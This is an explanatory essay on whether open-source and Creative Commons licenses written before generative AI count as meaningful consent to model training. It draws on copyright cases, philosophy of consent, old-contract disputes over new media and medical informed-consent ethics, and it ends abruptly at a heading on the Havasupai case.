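# Whether license terms written before AI training can count as meaningful consent

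## Licenses, model training and the question of consent

Companies and research groups train generative AI models on very large collections of existing text, code, images and sound. Much of that work went online under a license or a website's terms of service, often years before anyone used it to train these models. Programmers posted code under open-source licenses, photographers and encyclopedia editors used Creative Commons licenses, and people who answered questions on forums clicked through the site's terms. Lawyers, ethicists and contributors disagree about whether those older terms amount to consent to training.

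### What copyright reserves and what a license releases

Copyright attaches to an original work as soon as its author writes it down or saves it. *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) summarises the US rules as background to a survey of 574 software developers. Only the owner may copy the work, distribute it, make new works based on it (derivative works), or authorise others to do so. US law also forbids removing identifying information such as the author's name. Copyright protects only expression, so anyone may take the idea or method behind a program and write it again from scratch. A fair amount of what a model learns from code is probably ideas and methods.

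A license is the copyright holder's public statement permitting acts that copyright would otherwise forbid, often on conditions. Permissive software licenses (MIT, BSD, Apache) allow almost any use if the user keeps the copyright and license notices. Copyleft licenses, the best known of which is the GNU General Public License (GPL), also require anyone who distributes an adapted version to put it under the same license. Creative Commons, a nonprofit that writes licenses for text, images and other works, calls its version of this condition share-alike. Terms of service are a contract between a website and its users, and usually include a license from the user to the site.

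The copyright holder is often not the person who wrote or made the work. An employer usually owns the code its programmers write at work and can license it without asking them. A lot of training material also has no open license. *Open Source AI* (Benhamou, 2024) separates openly licensed data, such as Wikipedia's text, from images and posts that anyone can view but nobody has general permission to reuse. For those images and posts, the only earlier permission to interpret is whatever the poster granted the platform.

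### What happens to a work in training

Developers collect training data with crawlers, programs that follow links and save copies of web pages. For code, they copy whole public repositories. They then filter out duplicates, spam, unwanted languages and, in some projects, works under the wrong license. A developer's servers may therefore hold several copies of a work before training begins.

For a language model, software next cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model itself is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares this with the token that really came next. If the model gave that token probability p, the penalty, or loss, is −log p: close to zero when p is near 1, and larger as p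 shrinks. The program then works out how the loss would change if each weight w moved a little, and shifts the weight in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss averaged over a batch of text and η is a small step size. The program repeats this update over trillions of tokens, so a single forum answer is used in perhaps a handful of steps. Image generators usually learn to remove artificial noise from pictures instead, but their weights are updated in much the same way.

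A trained model can reproduce some of the works it was trained on, even though it does not store them as files. Stalnaker and colleagues describe this memorisation as a known problem, including in models of code. They cite research suggesting that people can still extract training data despite the usual safeguards against word-for-word output, for example by asking for it in a different style.

Copyright raises separate issues for data collection, model weights and output. Collecting the data makes copies of it. Lawyers disagree about whether the weights are a copy or a derivative work of the training data, and Benhamou urges caution in applying the software concept of a derivative work to AI. Output that closely matches an existing work is the most familiar kind of copying. In *Doe v. GitHub*, filed in November 2022, programmers allege that training GitHub's code-writing assistant, Copilot,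 on their open-source code broke its licenses, and that Copilot produces near-identical code without following the license terms.

### The licenses and the products, by date

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 1980s | The Massachusetts Institute of Technology releases software under early forms of the MIT License |
| June 1991 | The Free Software Foundation publishes GPL version 2 |
| December 2002 | Creative Commons publishes version 1.0 of its licenses |
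| June 2007 | The Free Software Foundation publishes GPL version 3 |
| September 2008 | Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, opens to the public |
| November 2013 | Creative Commons publishes version 4.0 |
| June 2021 | GitHub previews Copilot |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

GPL version 2 is thirty years older than Copilot, and even the newest license in the table is more than seven years older. Some people could still have imagined computers learning from published work when these licenses were written, since engineers were training spam filters and translation systems on collected text well before 2013, and search engines had been copying the web for even longer. But a contributor in 2008 could hardly have foreseen a commercial product that writes prose or code itself.

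People still choose these licenses. Someone who releases new code under the MIT License in 2026 uses the same terms as someone who did so in 2009, but very likely knows about Copilot. If knowledge matters to consent, the same text can express consent to AI training from the 2026 developer and not from the 2009 one, so when a person adopted a license matters more than when it was written.

### Permission, license and consent

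Arguments about training tend to conflate three questions: whether the law requires permission, whether the license grants it if so, and whether the contributor consented in a way that changes what others may rightly do. Such consent requires that the contributor knew enough, was free to refuse, and gave a permission that covered the act in question. Courts can settle the first two questions, but the third is a moral one, and a court can decide a case without reaching it.

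Suppose a programmer released a small date-handling library under the MIT License in 2009, and a company trained a code model on it in 2021. If US judges treat that training as fair use, the company needed no permission. If they do not, the license probably covers the copying anyway, since it lets anyone use and copy the software as long as they include the notice with copies or substantial portions of it. It is much harder to argue that the license covers a model later printing forty lines of the library without the notice. Neither legal answer settles whether the programmer consented to the training. The programmer was thinking of other programmers using the library in their own projects, and whether that permission extends to the model depends on how far consent applies to new uses.

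Someone can also consent without clearly granting a license. If the same programmer had attached no license, nobody would have had general permission to copy the code. But if the programmer had also written on a blog that AI companies were welcome to learn from it, few people would deny that the programmer had consented, though lawyers might argue over whether the post counts as a license.

A license condition is what a user must do in return for permission, so it binds only users who need permission. A reviewer who quotes two sentences of a novel does not have to meet the publisher's terms for reprinting it. Similarly, if training on a photograph is fair use, a "noncommercial" condition on that photograph does not legally restrict the training, and a permissively licensed work is in the same legal position as an unlicensed one. The condition may still be good evidence of what the photographer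 wanted. Contracts can work differently, since a person who has accepted a website's terms may have duties to that website that copyright alone would not impose.

Licenses figure less in the US litigation than a newcomer might expect, partly because tech companies have mostly defended training by arguing that they needed no permission. That defense leaves open whether anyone gave permission.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

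US fair use, in Section 107 of the Copyright Act, allows some uses of protected works without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use (including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work), the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. As of 5 November 2026, courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

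The two best-known rulings on generative models, both from June 2025, take different views of fair use. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) summarises *Bartz v. Anthropic* as finding that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a general library out of pirated copies was not. The parties then settled. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge thought such training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors had failed to develop the evidence. Each decision depends on the evidence in its own case, so neither offers much reassurance to a developer whose circumstances differ.

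The first appeals ruling came on 29 September 2026, against the legal research startup Ross Intelligence. Ross wanted a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, each containing a legal question and several passages graded by relevance. The drafters took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw database. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The Third Circuit panel held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use, because Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

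The ruling's relevance to ChatGPT or Copilot is uncertain. Ross's system returned existing passages rather than generating new ones. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, also noted before the argument that the headnotes were relatively uncreative and that Ross was a closer competitor than the defendants in the generative cases. The ruling is therefore strong evidence about training a direct rival on a company's own material, but much weaker evidence about general-purpose models. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote earlier in the year that judges were converging on the view that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, and the panel's decision does not squarely contradict that.

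Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court After Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit refused a rehearing on 2 December and that Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Some writers oppose the ruling. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by the authors' group Authors Alliance, sharply criticizes it as a disservice to fair use.

Thomson Reuters owns the copyright in the headnotes and had trained an AI search tool of its own on them, which required no license from anyone outside the company. Whether the editors who wrote the headnotes would have agreed to that training is a fair moral question, but the answer doesn't matter in a copyright suit between two companies.

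The European Union's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for data mining. The first lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works they can lawfully access for scientific research, and contracts cannot override it. The second, in Article 4, lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. The AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting those reservations. Some scholars doubt that Article 4 was meant to cover generative models. If it does, a commercial developer in Europe may train on a work whose rights holder has made no reservation, and a license written in 2009 is unlikely to contain one because the rule did not yet exist.

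### The positions in dispute

One position is that the license itself counts as consent. People who used open licenses chose them, usually from several options, and a permission addressed to everyone, by design, does not let the giver vet each use. A programmer who wanted a say over particular uses could have kept the rights. On this view, contributors accepted the risk that later uses would surprise them, and asking them again would undo what made open licensing useful.

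Others hold that the license is not consent, or at least not consent to AI training. In their view, people consent only to what they could have understood they were agreeing to, and a programmer in 2009 could not have foreseen a model that might compete for the same work. The strength of this view depends a good deal on whether training is a different kind of use from those that open licenses invited, or the same kind on a larger scale.

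The remaining position is that consent is the wrong standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, argues that training is a form of learning and that learning "by anyone" should not be at the mercy of rights holders. If that is right, a contributor's refusal would have carried no more weight than a novelist's wish that certain people not read the book. Opponents of AI companies can also reject the consent standard. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports copyright owners' complaint that these companies use their work to generate competing content that threatens their livelihoods. That complaint is about harm, and a programmer who knowingly agreed to training could still lose clients to the model.

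## How far a permission reaches when a new use appears

Suppose a developer released a small library for reading spreadsheet files under the MIT License in 2012. She pictured programmers adding it to their own projects and did not think of machine learning. In 2021 a company copied the library, along with millions of other files, to train a code model. She gave permission without being tricked or pressured, but it is hard to say whether that permission covered the company's use.

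In philosophy, the scope of consent is the range of acts that a person permits by consenting. In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) asks which principle determines that scope, which is a separate question from whether someone consented at all. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of letting a friend stay in a summer home. The host has agreed to something, but that doesn't settle whether the friend may bring a partner or a dog.

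### What fixes the scope of consent

The most natural answer is that a permission reaches as far as its giver intends. On the mental account, as Woodard describes it, a host who invites a friend over has consented to the friend's dog only if the host intends to release the friend from a duty to leave it at home. The argument for this account is based on autonomy. People value consent because it lets them control what others may do to them and their things, and that control is worth little if they can't decide what they are consenting to.

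Defenders of the account disagree about which intention matters. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, contrasts Heidi Hurd, who takes consent to be intending that the act happen, with Larry Alexander, who takes it to be intending to forgo a complaint about the act. That debate is mostly about sex, where there are usually two people and a fairly definite act. The difference between the two versions is much larger for open licenses. The 2012 developer may have intended that programmers reuse her library, but she had no intention about model training, so on Hurd's version she did not consent to it. A decision not to complain can be far more general. If she decided in 2012 that she would have no complaint whatever anyone did with the code, then on Alexander's version she consented to the training even though she had never thought of it.

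Hurd and Alexander agree that consent is only an attitude. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) argue in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* that it exists whether or not the giver tells anyone. In a counterexample from Dougherty's book, a joyrider breaks into and takes a car whose owner would happily lend it to anybody but has never told anyone. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, counts this among the book's successful cases, since the owner's private willingness doesn't seem to make the joyride consensual. Similarly, few programmers would say they had permission to reuse code from a repository with no license just because its owner privately wouldn't mind.

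The rival communication account also requires the other person's understanding, which philosophers call "uptake". An act falls within someone's consent only when the giver intends to permit it and the receiver correctly reads the giver's behavior that way. Woodard explains that uptake matters because consent is supposed to give people control over what others do, and they don't really have that control unless others act because of that consent.

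This account fits awkwardly with a license that has no particular recipient. Nobody has read the developer's license file on the day she uploads it, so each user would receive consent only on reading it. A company whose crawler copied every public repository without looking at the license files would have received no consent, even if she was happy for anyone to use the code. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros thinks an attempt to communicate is enough. Dougherty, in a reply to Tadros, was not persuaded, though the account in the 2021 book does not require uptake either.

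Both accounts treat the giver's intention as necessary, but Dougherty argues that it isn't. Woodard illustrates the point with the summer home. The host says "Please, bring your dog!", believing the friend's dog is a golden retriever, but it is a Labrador. The friend may bring the Labrador, and that seems true even if the host privately objected to Labradors. The host's public words count for more than the host's private intention. US contract law has a similar rule. According to a comment in the Restatement, an influential summary of that law reproduced in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, judges should follow the intention a party showed rather than a different one the party kept hidden.

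Dougherty's replacement is the Due Diligence Principle, which Ichikawa quotes in full. Its first condition is that the giver has consented and not withdrawn the consent. Second, the reliable evidence the receiver already has must sufficiently support reading the consent as intended to apply to the act. Third, the evidence the receiver would have after making the inquiries he or she ought to make must also sufficiently support that reading. Conventions, context and knowledge of the person all count as evidence, and Woodard adds that how much is enough depends partly on the consequences of a misunderstanding. Dougherty argues for the principle on the ground that consent matters because the receiver can cite it to the giver as a justification. For the 2012 developer, the evidence would include the license text, the custom among programmers of relying on the wording of licenses, anything she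 had written about her aims, and the answer she would give if asked by email.

Ichikawa objects that the principle confuses two duties. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor can't tell whether the patient understood. On Dougherty's account, the patient has not yet consented to the biopsy. If the doctor then learns more about how the patient usually speaks, the consent comes to cover the biopsy, although the patient has done nothing more. Likewise, her MIT license might have covered training in 2021 and then stopped covering it once enough other developers had complained in public, although she hadn't changed the file.

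Ichikawa proposes instead that the patient's consent either covered the biopsy or didn't, and that the doctor has a separate duty to make sure. This seems the better way to treat licenses, because the scope of the permission stays fixed, and a company that had the licensor's consent could still be faulted for not taking care to find out.

### Not intending a use, excluding it and permitting anything

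Three developers could have uploaded the same license file in 2012 with different intentions. Whether training a model falls within each developer's consent depends on which account of consent is used.

| What the developer had in mind | Mental account | Communication account | Evidential account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers reusing the library, and nothing beyond that | No | No | Depends on the license text, custom and what the company could have learned |
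| A private objection to machines learning from the code | No | No | Same as above, unless the company could have discovered the objection |
| Any use whatever | Yes on Alexander's version, doubtful on Hurd's | Yes, if the company read the license that way | Same as above |

The running example fits both the top row and the bottom row. A person who never thought about machine learning can't have objected to it specifically, but she could have meant to permit only the uses she pictured, or any use at all. Developers probably differ on this, and some may not remember which they meant.

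Failing to intend a use is different from intending to exclude it. A developer who says in 2026 "I would have refused if anyone had asked me" never actually refused. Her surprise shows that she hadn't pictured training, not that she had ruled it out, though it is a good reason for a company to ask before using her code again. Exclusions can also be general. Someone might have resolved in 2012 that nobody should use her work to put other programmers out of a job, and that might rule out training a code model even though she had never heard of one. If she also meant to allow any use whatever, her intentions conflict, and the mental account as Woodard states it covers only cases without such conflicts.

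General permissions cover things the giver never thought of. A host who tells a guest to help herself to anything in the kitchen has permitted her to eat a jar of pickles that the host forgot buying. General permissions would be nearly useless if the giver had to think of each item. But the guest may not take the oven, even though it is in the kitchen, because everyone understands that the offer was about food. A general permission seems to cover things the giver didn't think of only if they are of the kind it was about.

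If a developer released a library for opening spreadsheets in 2012, under a license that lets people deal in the software "without restriction", her permission can be read in two ways when someone trains an AI model on the code. On the wide reading, she gave permission to use the code as such, which would include training. The library's users already included companies that she had never heard of and might have disliked. On the narrow reading, she gave permission to run, change and pass on a working program, while the model uses the file as an example of how people write code. But programmers have always read open-source code to learn from it, and nobody thought they were exceeding the license. The wording of the license supports the wide reading more, and what people usually did with such libraries in 2012 supports the narrow one more.

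The same choice arises when we turn to public evidence. Under Dougherty's principle, the evidence must support interpreting the developer as intending her license to apply to the company's act. The company has that evidence if it reads "without restriction" as covering any kind of use, but much less if it reads the phrase as covering only any way of using a program, since it knew that a developer in 2012 was unlikely to have code models in mind. Woodard's complaint that the principle gives little guidance in messy cases applies here, because the developer and the company would disagree about what a reasonable person should infer, and the principle doesn't define "reasonable".

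Convention might help determine how far the permission reaches. Dougherty tentatively suggested in the 2019 paper that the ethics of consent to the use of property may be partly conventional. For example, whether strangers may roam across a landowner's fields may depend on local statutes. If something similar is true of published code, the scope of the 2012 license depends on what open-source programmers generally took such licenses to allow. That would favor covering surprising uses in general, but in 2012 there was no settled convention about AI training.

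### Old contracts and new media

US judges have dealt with commercial disputes of this kind since sound films appeared. Someone grants rights in a play, song or novel, a new way of selling the work emerges, and the parties argue about who holds the rights to the new use.

In 1930 Hans Bartsch acquired the film rights to a German musical play, known in the United States as *Maytime*, and assigned them to Warner Brothers. The rights passed to MGM, which made a film and in 1958 began licensing it for television. Bartsch's widow sued. The contract gave Warner Brothers the right to "vend, license and exhibit" the films worldwide. In *Bartsch v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, Inc.*, a Second Circuit panel ruled for MGM, holding that this right included television (Friendly, 1968).

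Friendly's reasoning is more useful here than the result. The trial judge had relied on another phrase, which covered cinematography and "any process analogous thereto". Friendly thought that calling television analogous to cinematography stretched the word too far, and relied instead on the breadth of "exhibit". The widow pointed out that Warner Brothers had obtained express television rights in some other contracts of 1930. Friendly answered that the company might have copied the words of Bartsch's own grant, or thought general words were the better tactic. Bartsch was dead and the Warner lawyer could not remember the negotiation, so Friendly gave up on finding out what the parties had intended.

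Friendly had to choose between two default rules. One would limit "motion picture rights" to the undisputed core of the phrase, films shown in cinemas. The other would allow any use that could reasonably fall within the medium as the contract described it. Friendly chose the second, reasoning that if the words are broad enough to cover the new use, the person granting the rights should have negotiated an exception. This rule decides who bears the risk when nobody knows what the parties meant, so the ruling is weak evidence that Bartsch agreed to television in any ordinary sense.

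The opinion also contains limits that matter for the developer. Well-informed people in the film industry already saw television coming in 1930, and Bartsch was an experienced businessman. Friendly distinguished an earlier New York case, *Kirke La Shelle*, in which the new medium had been completely unknown when the parties signed. In *Ettore*, the Third Circuit had refused to read a 1935 grant of film rights as including television, partly because the grantor was a prizefighter and the judges doubted it was fair to treat him as knowing about the new medium. IP in Brief's *Old Wine in New Bottles* (2010) accordingly presents the *Bartsch* rule as applying at least where the new medium was not wholly unknown at the time.

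In *Cohen v. Paramount*, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit held in 1988 that a license to use a song in a film did not extend to distributing the film on videocassette. Herbert Cohen had licensed the song for *Medium Cool* in 1969, allowing exhibition in theaters and "by means of television". Paramount later sold about 2,725 videocassettes of the film for a little over $69,000, according to Film Suits' *Medium Cool*, a page in an archive of movie litigation. Paramount argued that the license covered the cassettes because people watched them on television sets. Judge Proctor Hug rejected that argument, writing "We cannot agree" in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Movie Artists May Cash In on Videotapes*.

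Random House lost a similar argument about e-books. Its contracts gave it the right to "print, publish and sell the work(s) in book form". RosettaBooks got digital rights from the authors and published eight of the titles, five of them by Kurt Vonnegut. Publishers Weekly's *Court Denies Random Bid to Block Rosetta E-Books* (2001) reports that on 11 July 2001 Judge Sidney Stein refused to stop the sales, finding that "book form" did not include e-books. The ruling denied a preliminary injunction, and an appeals court affirmed it the following year.

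The contract in *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* had the broadest wording of the four. In 1939 Igor Stravinsky licensed Disney to record *The Rite of Spring* for *Fantasia* "in any manner, medium or form", as quoted in FindLaw's *Second Circuit Reversal Regarding Disney's Fantasia On Videocassettes*. Disney released the film on video in 1991, and Stravinsky's publisher sued over the foreign sales. The trial judge ruled that the license did not cover video. The Second Circuit overturned that ruling in 1998, but Film Suits' *Fantasia* reports that it vacated the judgment, so neither side got a final decision on scope.

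These outcomes differ mostly because of the wording. Cohen's license named a channel and Random House's contracts named a form, and in both cases the judges limited the grant to what was named. "Exhibit" named neither, and Stravinsky's words expressly covered every medium. The MIT License is much closer to Stravinsky's. If a court read it the way courts read these contracts, the company would probably have the stronger argument about the 2012 library. That isn't certain, because Friendly held that state law governs such contracts, and courts have started from different assumptions about how to read them.

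### Private deals and public offers

The analogy with the developer has several weak points, and they do not all favor her.

In the entertainment cases, two parties had bargained, or could have. Friendly's remark that Bartsch could have asked for an exception makes sense for a businessman negotiating a contract. The developer had nobody to negotiate with. She copied a standard text into a file, and in 2012 none of the widely used licenses had a clause about training. She could have written her own, but she would have had to foresee the problem, and unusual terms put users off. She resembles the prizefighter in *Ettore* more than Bartsch, at least in her knowledge of law and the future of AI. Machine learning from published text was already in use by 2012, so it is hard to bring her within *Kirke La Shelle*. But a hobbyist had much less reason to think about it than a theatrical rights dealer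 in 1930 had to think about television.

The cases also differ in payment. Warner Brothers bought broad rights, and such a buyer can say that it paid for the breadth. Most of these disputes were about money from a medium that nobody had priced. Film Suits reports that *Fantasia* was not a financial success in 1940, and that the video release later made a reported $190 million. The conductor's executor and the orchestra, which had received $2,500 for its part in the 1939 recording, also went to court over the video release. A developer who gave her code away cannot claim that she sold future uses for too little. Some people would say that this weakens her complaint, because she had already declined to charge for any use. Others would read a gift more narrowly than a sale, because the recipient has given up nothing for the doubtful part of the permission.

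The cases also rest on facts that don't apply to developers. Friendly relied on the contract's words partly because the people who could have explained them were dead or had forgotten. Most developers who chose a license in 2012 are alive, and many have left a working email address in the repository. Friendly also worried that a narrow reading would produce a deadlock, with the film's owner and the play's owner each able to keep *Maytime* off television. An open license doesn't create that deadlock, because it is not exclusive and the developer can still give anyone a separate permission. The difficulty for a company training a model is the number of people it would have to ask.

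A deeper difference is the kind of use. Television, cassettes and e-books all delivered the same film or novel to an audience, whereas training a model delivers the library to nobody, at least when the model doesn't reproduce it. The judges were deciding whether a new way of showing a work was still showing it. With training, the first question is whether the license deals with that kind of use at all. These cases are therefore little help in choosing between the wide and narrow readings of the developer's permission, though in them judges did give broad words broad effect when the new use closely resembled the old one.

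Bartsch and Warner Brothers had correspondence, earlier deals and industry habits that a judge could in principle examine for a shared understanding. Someone who finds a library on GitHub has only a license file and perhaps a short description. There is no private understanding to recover, so the license's meaning depends almost entirely on its words. This strongly favors the company, because a reader can't know about a limit the developer had in mind but didn't state.

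### Users' reliance and the giver's surprise

Open licenses are useful because strangers can rely on them without asking. Suppose a programmer put the spreadsheet library into a hospital's billing system in 2014 after reading the license and seeing no limit on who could use the code. If the developer could later withdraw permission by explaining that she had never pictured hospitals, nobody could safely use anything under the MIT License. Ichikawa similarly objects that Dougherty's principle would require a doctor with a foreign degree to check whether each patient secretly objects to foreign-trained doctors, whenever such prejudice was a real possibility locally. Applied to code, the principle would require an arms manufacturer, an advertising firm or a direct competitor to write to the developer before using a library whose license already lets everyone use it.

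Publication also matters here. In an example from Dougherty's 2019 paper, Harriet leaves a scarf at a party and privately decides not to collect it, then changes her mind and asks for it back. She is entitled to it because she had not indicated her decision to anyone. The developer, by contrast, put her permission where anyone could read it, and other people made plans based on it. That is a good reason to hold her to the public meaning of her words, even if she meant something narrower.

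But reliance on a license protects the people who relied on it. Some teams gave up a great deal of training data so that they could use only permissively licensed code, and they have a strong claim against a developer who objects afterwards. A company that copied every public repository, and would have done the same without any licenses, has a weaker claim. Dougherty would still let it cite the license, because evidence can count as available even when the receiver has not noticed it. Woodard doubts that anyone can justify an act by consent they didn't know about, which seems right here. The license may show that the company did not need to apologize for copying, but it can't have been the company's reason for thinking the copying was acceptable.

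Reliance can also justify a use without showing that anyone consented to it. The hospital's programmer would have a fair claim to keep using the library even if the developer had meant to allow only hobby projects, because removing it would harm people who did nothing wrong. A person can lose the standing to complain without ever having agreed. So a training team that relied on the license in good faith may not have wronged the developer, even if she never consented to what it did. If she did agree to training, that would count as informed consent only if she knew enough in 2012 about what she was agreeing to.

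Her surprise carries the most weight when respecting it burdens users least. Undoing a model trained in 2021 would be expensive and would penalize the company for having relied on the license. Leaving one small library out of the next training run would cost almost nothing, provided the company knows she objects. If many developers object, leaving out their code costs more, but their objections are also stronger evidence that the company misjudged what the license was for. The MIT License does not oblige anyone to honor such an objection, and the hospital could reasonably ignore it. A company that keeps training on her code after hearing from her can still cite the 2012 license, but it has much better evidence of what she wants.

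## What informed-consent ethics requires

Doctors and medical researchers have debated for decades how much a person has to know before their consent counts. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made the subject's voluntary consent essential, and since the 1970s bioethicists have spelled out what makes consent valid. They developed this standard for surgery and drug trials, so it may not suit a software license, but it is the most detailed account of what the 2012 developer would have had to know.

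### Two senses of informed consent

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two senses of informed consent in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*. In the first sense, consent is an autonomous authorization, in which a person who substantially understands a plan, and whom nobody else controls, intentionally gives a professional permission to carry it out. In the second, consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the approved form. A patient who signs without understanding the form has consented only in the second sense. *TwiC or treat?*, a paper on clinical trials, warns that the two are easy to confuse where compliance is a major concern.

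Open licensing also has rules, but they are much less demanding than a hospital's, and nobody checks whether an owner who attaches a license file has read or understood it. So the developer consented in the institutional sense by uploading the file, at least to whatever the license covers. It is less clear that she autonomously authorized model training.

Bioethicists usually look for five things in an autonomous authorization. The person must be able to make the decision (capacity). Whoever wants to act must explain what the act involves, including its risks and alternatives (disclosure), and the person must grasp the explanation (understanding). Nobody may force or manipulate the person into agreeing (voluntariness). The person must also actually give permission, not just go along (authorization). The encyclopedia.com entry *Informed Consent* lists seven elements, adding the professional's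 recommendation and the patient's decision.

### The five conditions and the developer of 2012

An adult who can write a library for reading spreadsheets can decide whether to give it away, so she meets the capacity condition. But some people who publish code are teenagers, and crawlers don't check ages, so a company can't assume that everyone whose code it copies has the capacity to consent.

The developer's choice of license was probably voluntary too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, most philosophers define coercion, roughly, as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree, and nobody threatened her. The standard licenses gave her a slightly narrow choice, but on one view in the entry, poor options undermine consent only when the offer itself unfairly restricts them, and no AI company had limited hers. If her employer chose the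 license, she made no choice, and any consent was the employer's.

The medical model of consent doesn't fit this case because it requires disclosure first. In a hospital, the person who wants to act explains the procedure to the patient before getting permission. The developer published her permission first, and the company copied the library nine years later without telling her. Whether the company owed her an explanation depends on the standard. It probably didn't under professional custom, because programmers rarely tell authors that they have reused a library. But US and English courts have largely moved away from custom, and a common alternative is to require disclosure of what a reasonable patient would want to know. A reasonable developer would probably want to know that a product trained on her code might write code for her customers.

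Disclosure matters mostly because it leads to understanding, so a patient who is a specialist in the relevant field doesn't need the explanation. The 2012 developer didn't know about code models, and no one could have told her. This doesn't necessarily invalidate her consent, since bioethicists accept that patients can give informed consent to a trial whose side effects nobody has discovered yet. Under the US research rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), researchers must, where appropriate, tell subjects that a treatment may involve risks that are currently unforeseeable. A patient who has been told this at least knows that her information is incomplete.

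Some philosophers hold that consent can be valid when people know that they poorly understand what they are agreeing to and go ahead anyway. The developer might have consented in this way by licensing her code "without restriction", if she had thought about those words. We can't tell from the repository whether she did or just pasted in the usual file, and she may not remember. Her case also differs from the patient's. The patient doesn't know all the effects of the drug, but she knows she is taking a drug. If training is a different kind of act from the reuse that open licenses invited, the developer didn't know about the act itself.

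The developer certainly authorized something, and a license file is a much clearer grant of permission than a patient silently holding out an arm for a blood test. But *TwiC or treat?* considers patients who are told in advance that researchers may enroll them in future, unspecified trials, and who can refuse. It argues that agreeing on those terms falls short of an autonomous authorization, even for patients who have agreed to each procedure. The developer knew less than those patients, who knew that the later use would be a medical trial, so by this standard she did not authorize training.

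That standard is demanding, and some bioethicists reject it. Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, challenge the view that consent is valid only when it is an autonomous authorization. On their model, validity depends on whether the person seeking consent treated the other person fairly. This suits a license better in one way, because nobody has to work out what the developer was thinking. But she and the company never dealt with each other. If the fairness test applies at all, it applies in 2021, when the company knew what it was building and she did not. Doctors who find that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should make some effort to explain again, even if their first explanation was excellent. Similarly, the company had good reason to think that most people who wrote older code had not foreseen its product.

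### Stored samples and broad consent

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem with stored blood and tissue. A person gives a sample for one study, and years later someone wants to use it for another. In the United States, the Common Rule governs federally funded research on people, and institutional review boards apply it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*, if the original consent form doesn't adequately describe the new research, researchers must find the donors and ask for their consent, get a waiver from the board, or remove identifying details from the material.

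Since the rule's 2018 revision, researchers can also ask donors at the start for broad consent, which covers a described range of future studies without telling donors about each one. The description must be full enough that a "reasonable person would expect" the consent to permit the later research. Researchers must also describe the kinds of institutions that might use the samples and how long the samples may be kept, which can be indefinitely. Unless researchers plan to give details of each study, they must warn donors that some of the studies might be ones the donors would have refused. Where appropriate, they must mention that someone may profit.

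The MIT License does well on a few of these points. It allows people to sell copies, so anyone who read it could expect companies to profit. It has no end date, and anybody may use the code. But it doesn't describe a range of purposes, and it contains no warning that the author might have refused some uses. It is therefore closer to what bioethicists call general consent, or carte blanche, which they usually disapprove of. The "reasonable person" test is also harder for an AI company to meet than a test of the license's wording. A reasonable programmer in 2012 would have expected the license to let a bank use the library, but probably would not have thought about AI models.

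Broad consent also comes with supervision. HHS (2017), the US health department, describes an exemption under which a review board still makes a limited check of the later research. Institutions also have to track what each donor agreed to. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* page gives this burden as a reason for not offering broad consent, though one university's policy doesn't show how common that decision is. An open license has neither a review board nor a tracking system behind it, so whether it counts as meaningful consent depends more on the license terms themselves.

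A defender of AI training could reasonably point to the exceptions to the consent requirement. A review board may waive consent if the research involves no more than minimal risk, researchers could not practicably do it otherwise, and the waiver won't adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. Asking millions of authors is impracticable, and one file in a training set probably does its author no measurable harm. The rights condition is harder to meet because courts are still deciding whether training infringes authors' rights. The Common Rule also requires a board to make and document these findings, whereas AI companies mostly make such judgments about their own projects.

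The other option, removing names, works badly for code. It protects a blood donor's privacy, and US regulators treat research on fully delinked samples as outside the rule. But a programmer who chose the MIT License asked that copies keep the copyright notice with her name on it. Even with blood, removing names doesn't solve every problem. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*, a paper on lessons from the Human Genome Diversity Panel, points out that research can stigmatize a group if the samples still carry the group's name, and that unexpected uses can violate donors' trust.

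### The Havasupai and Arizona State University

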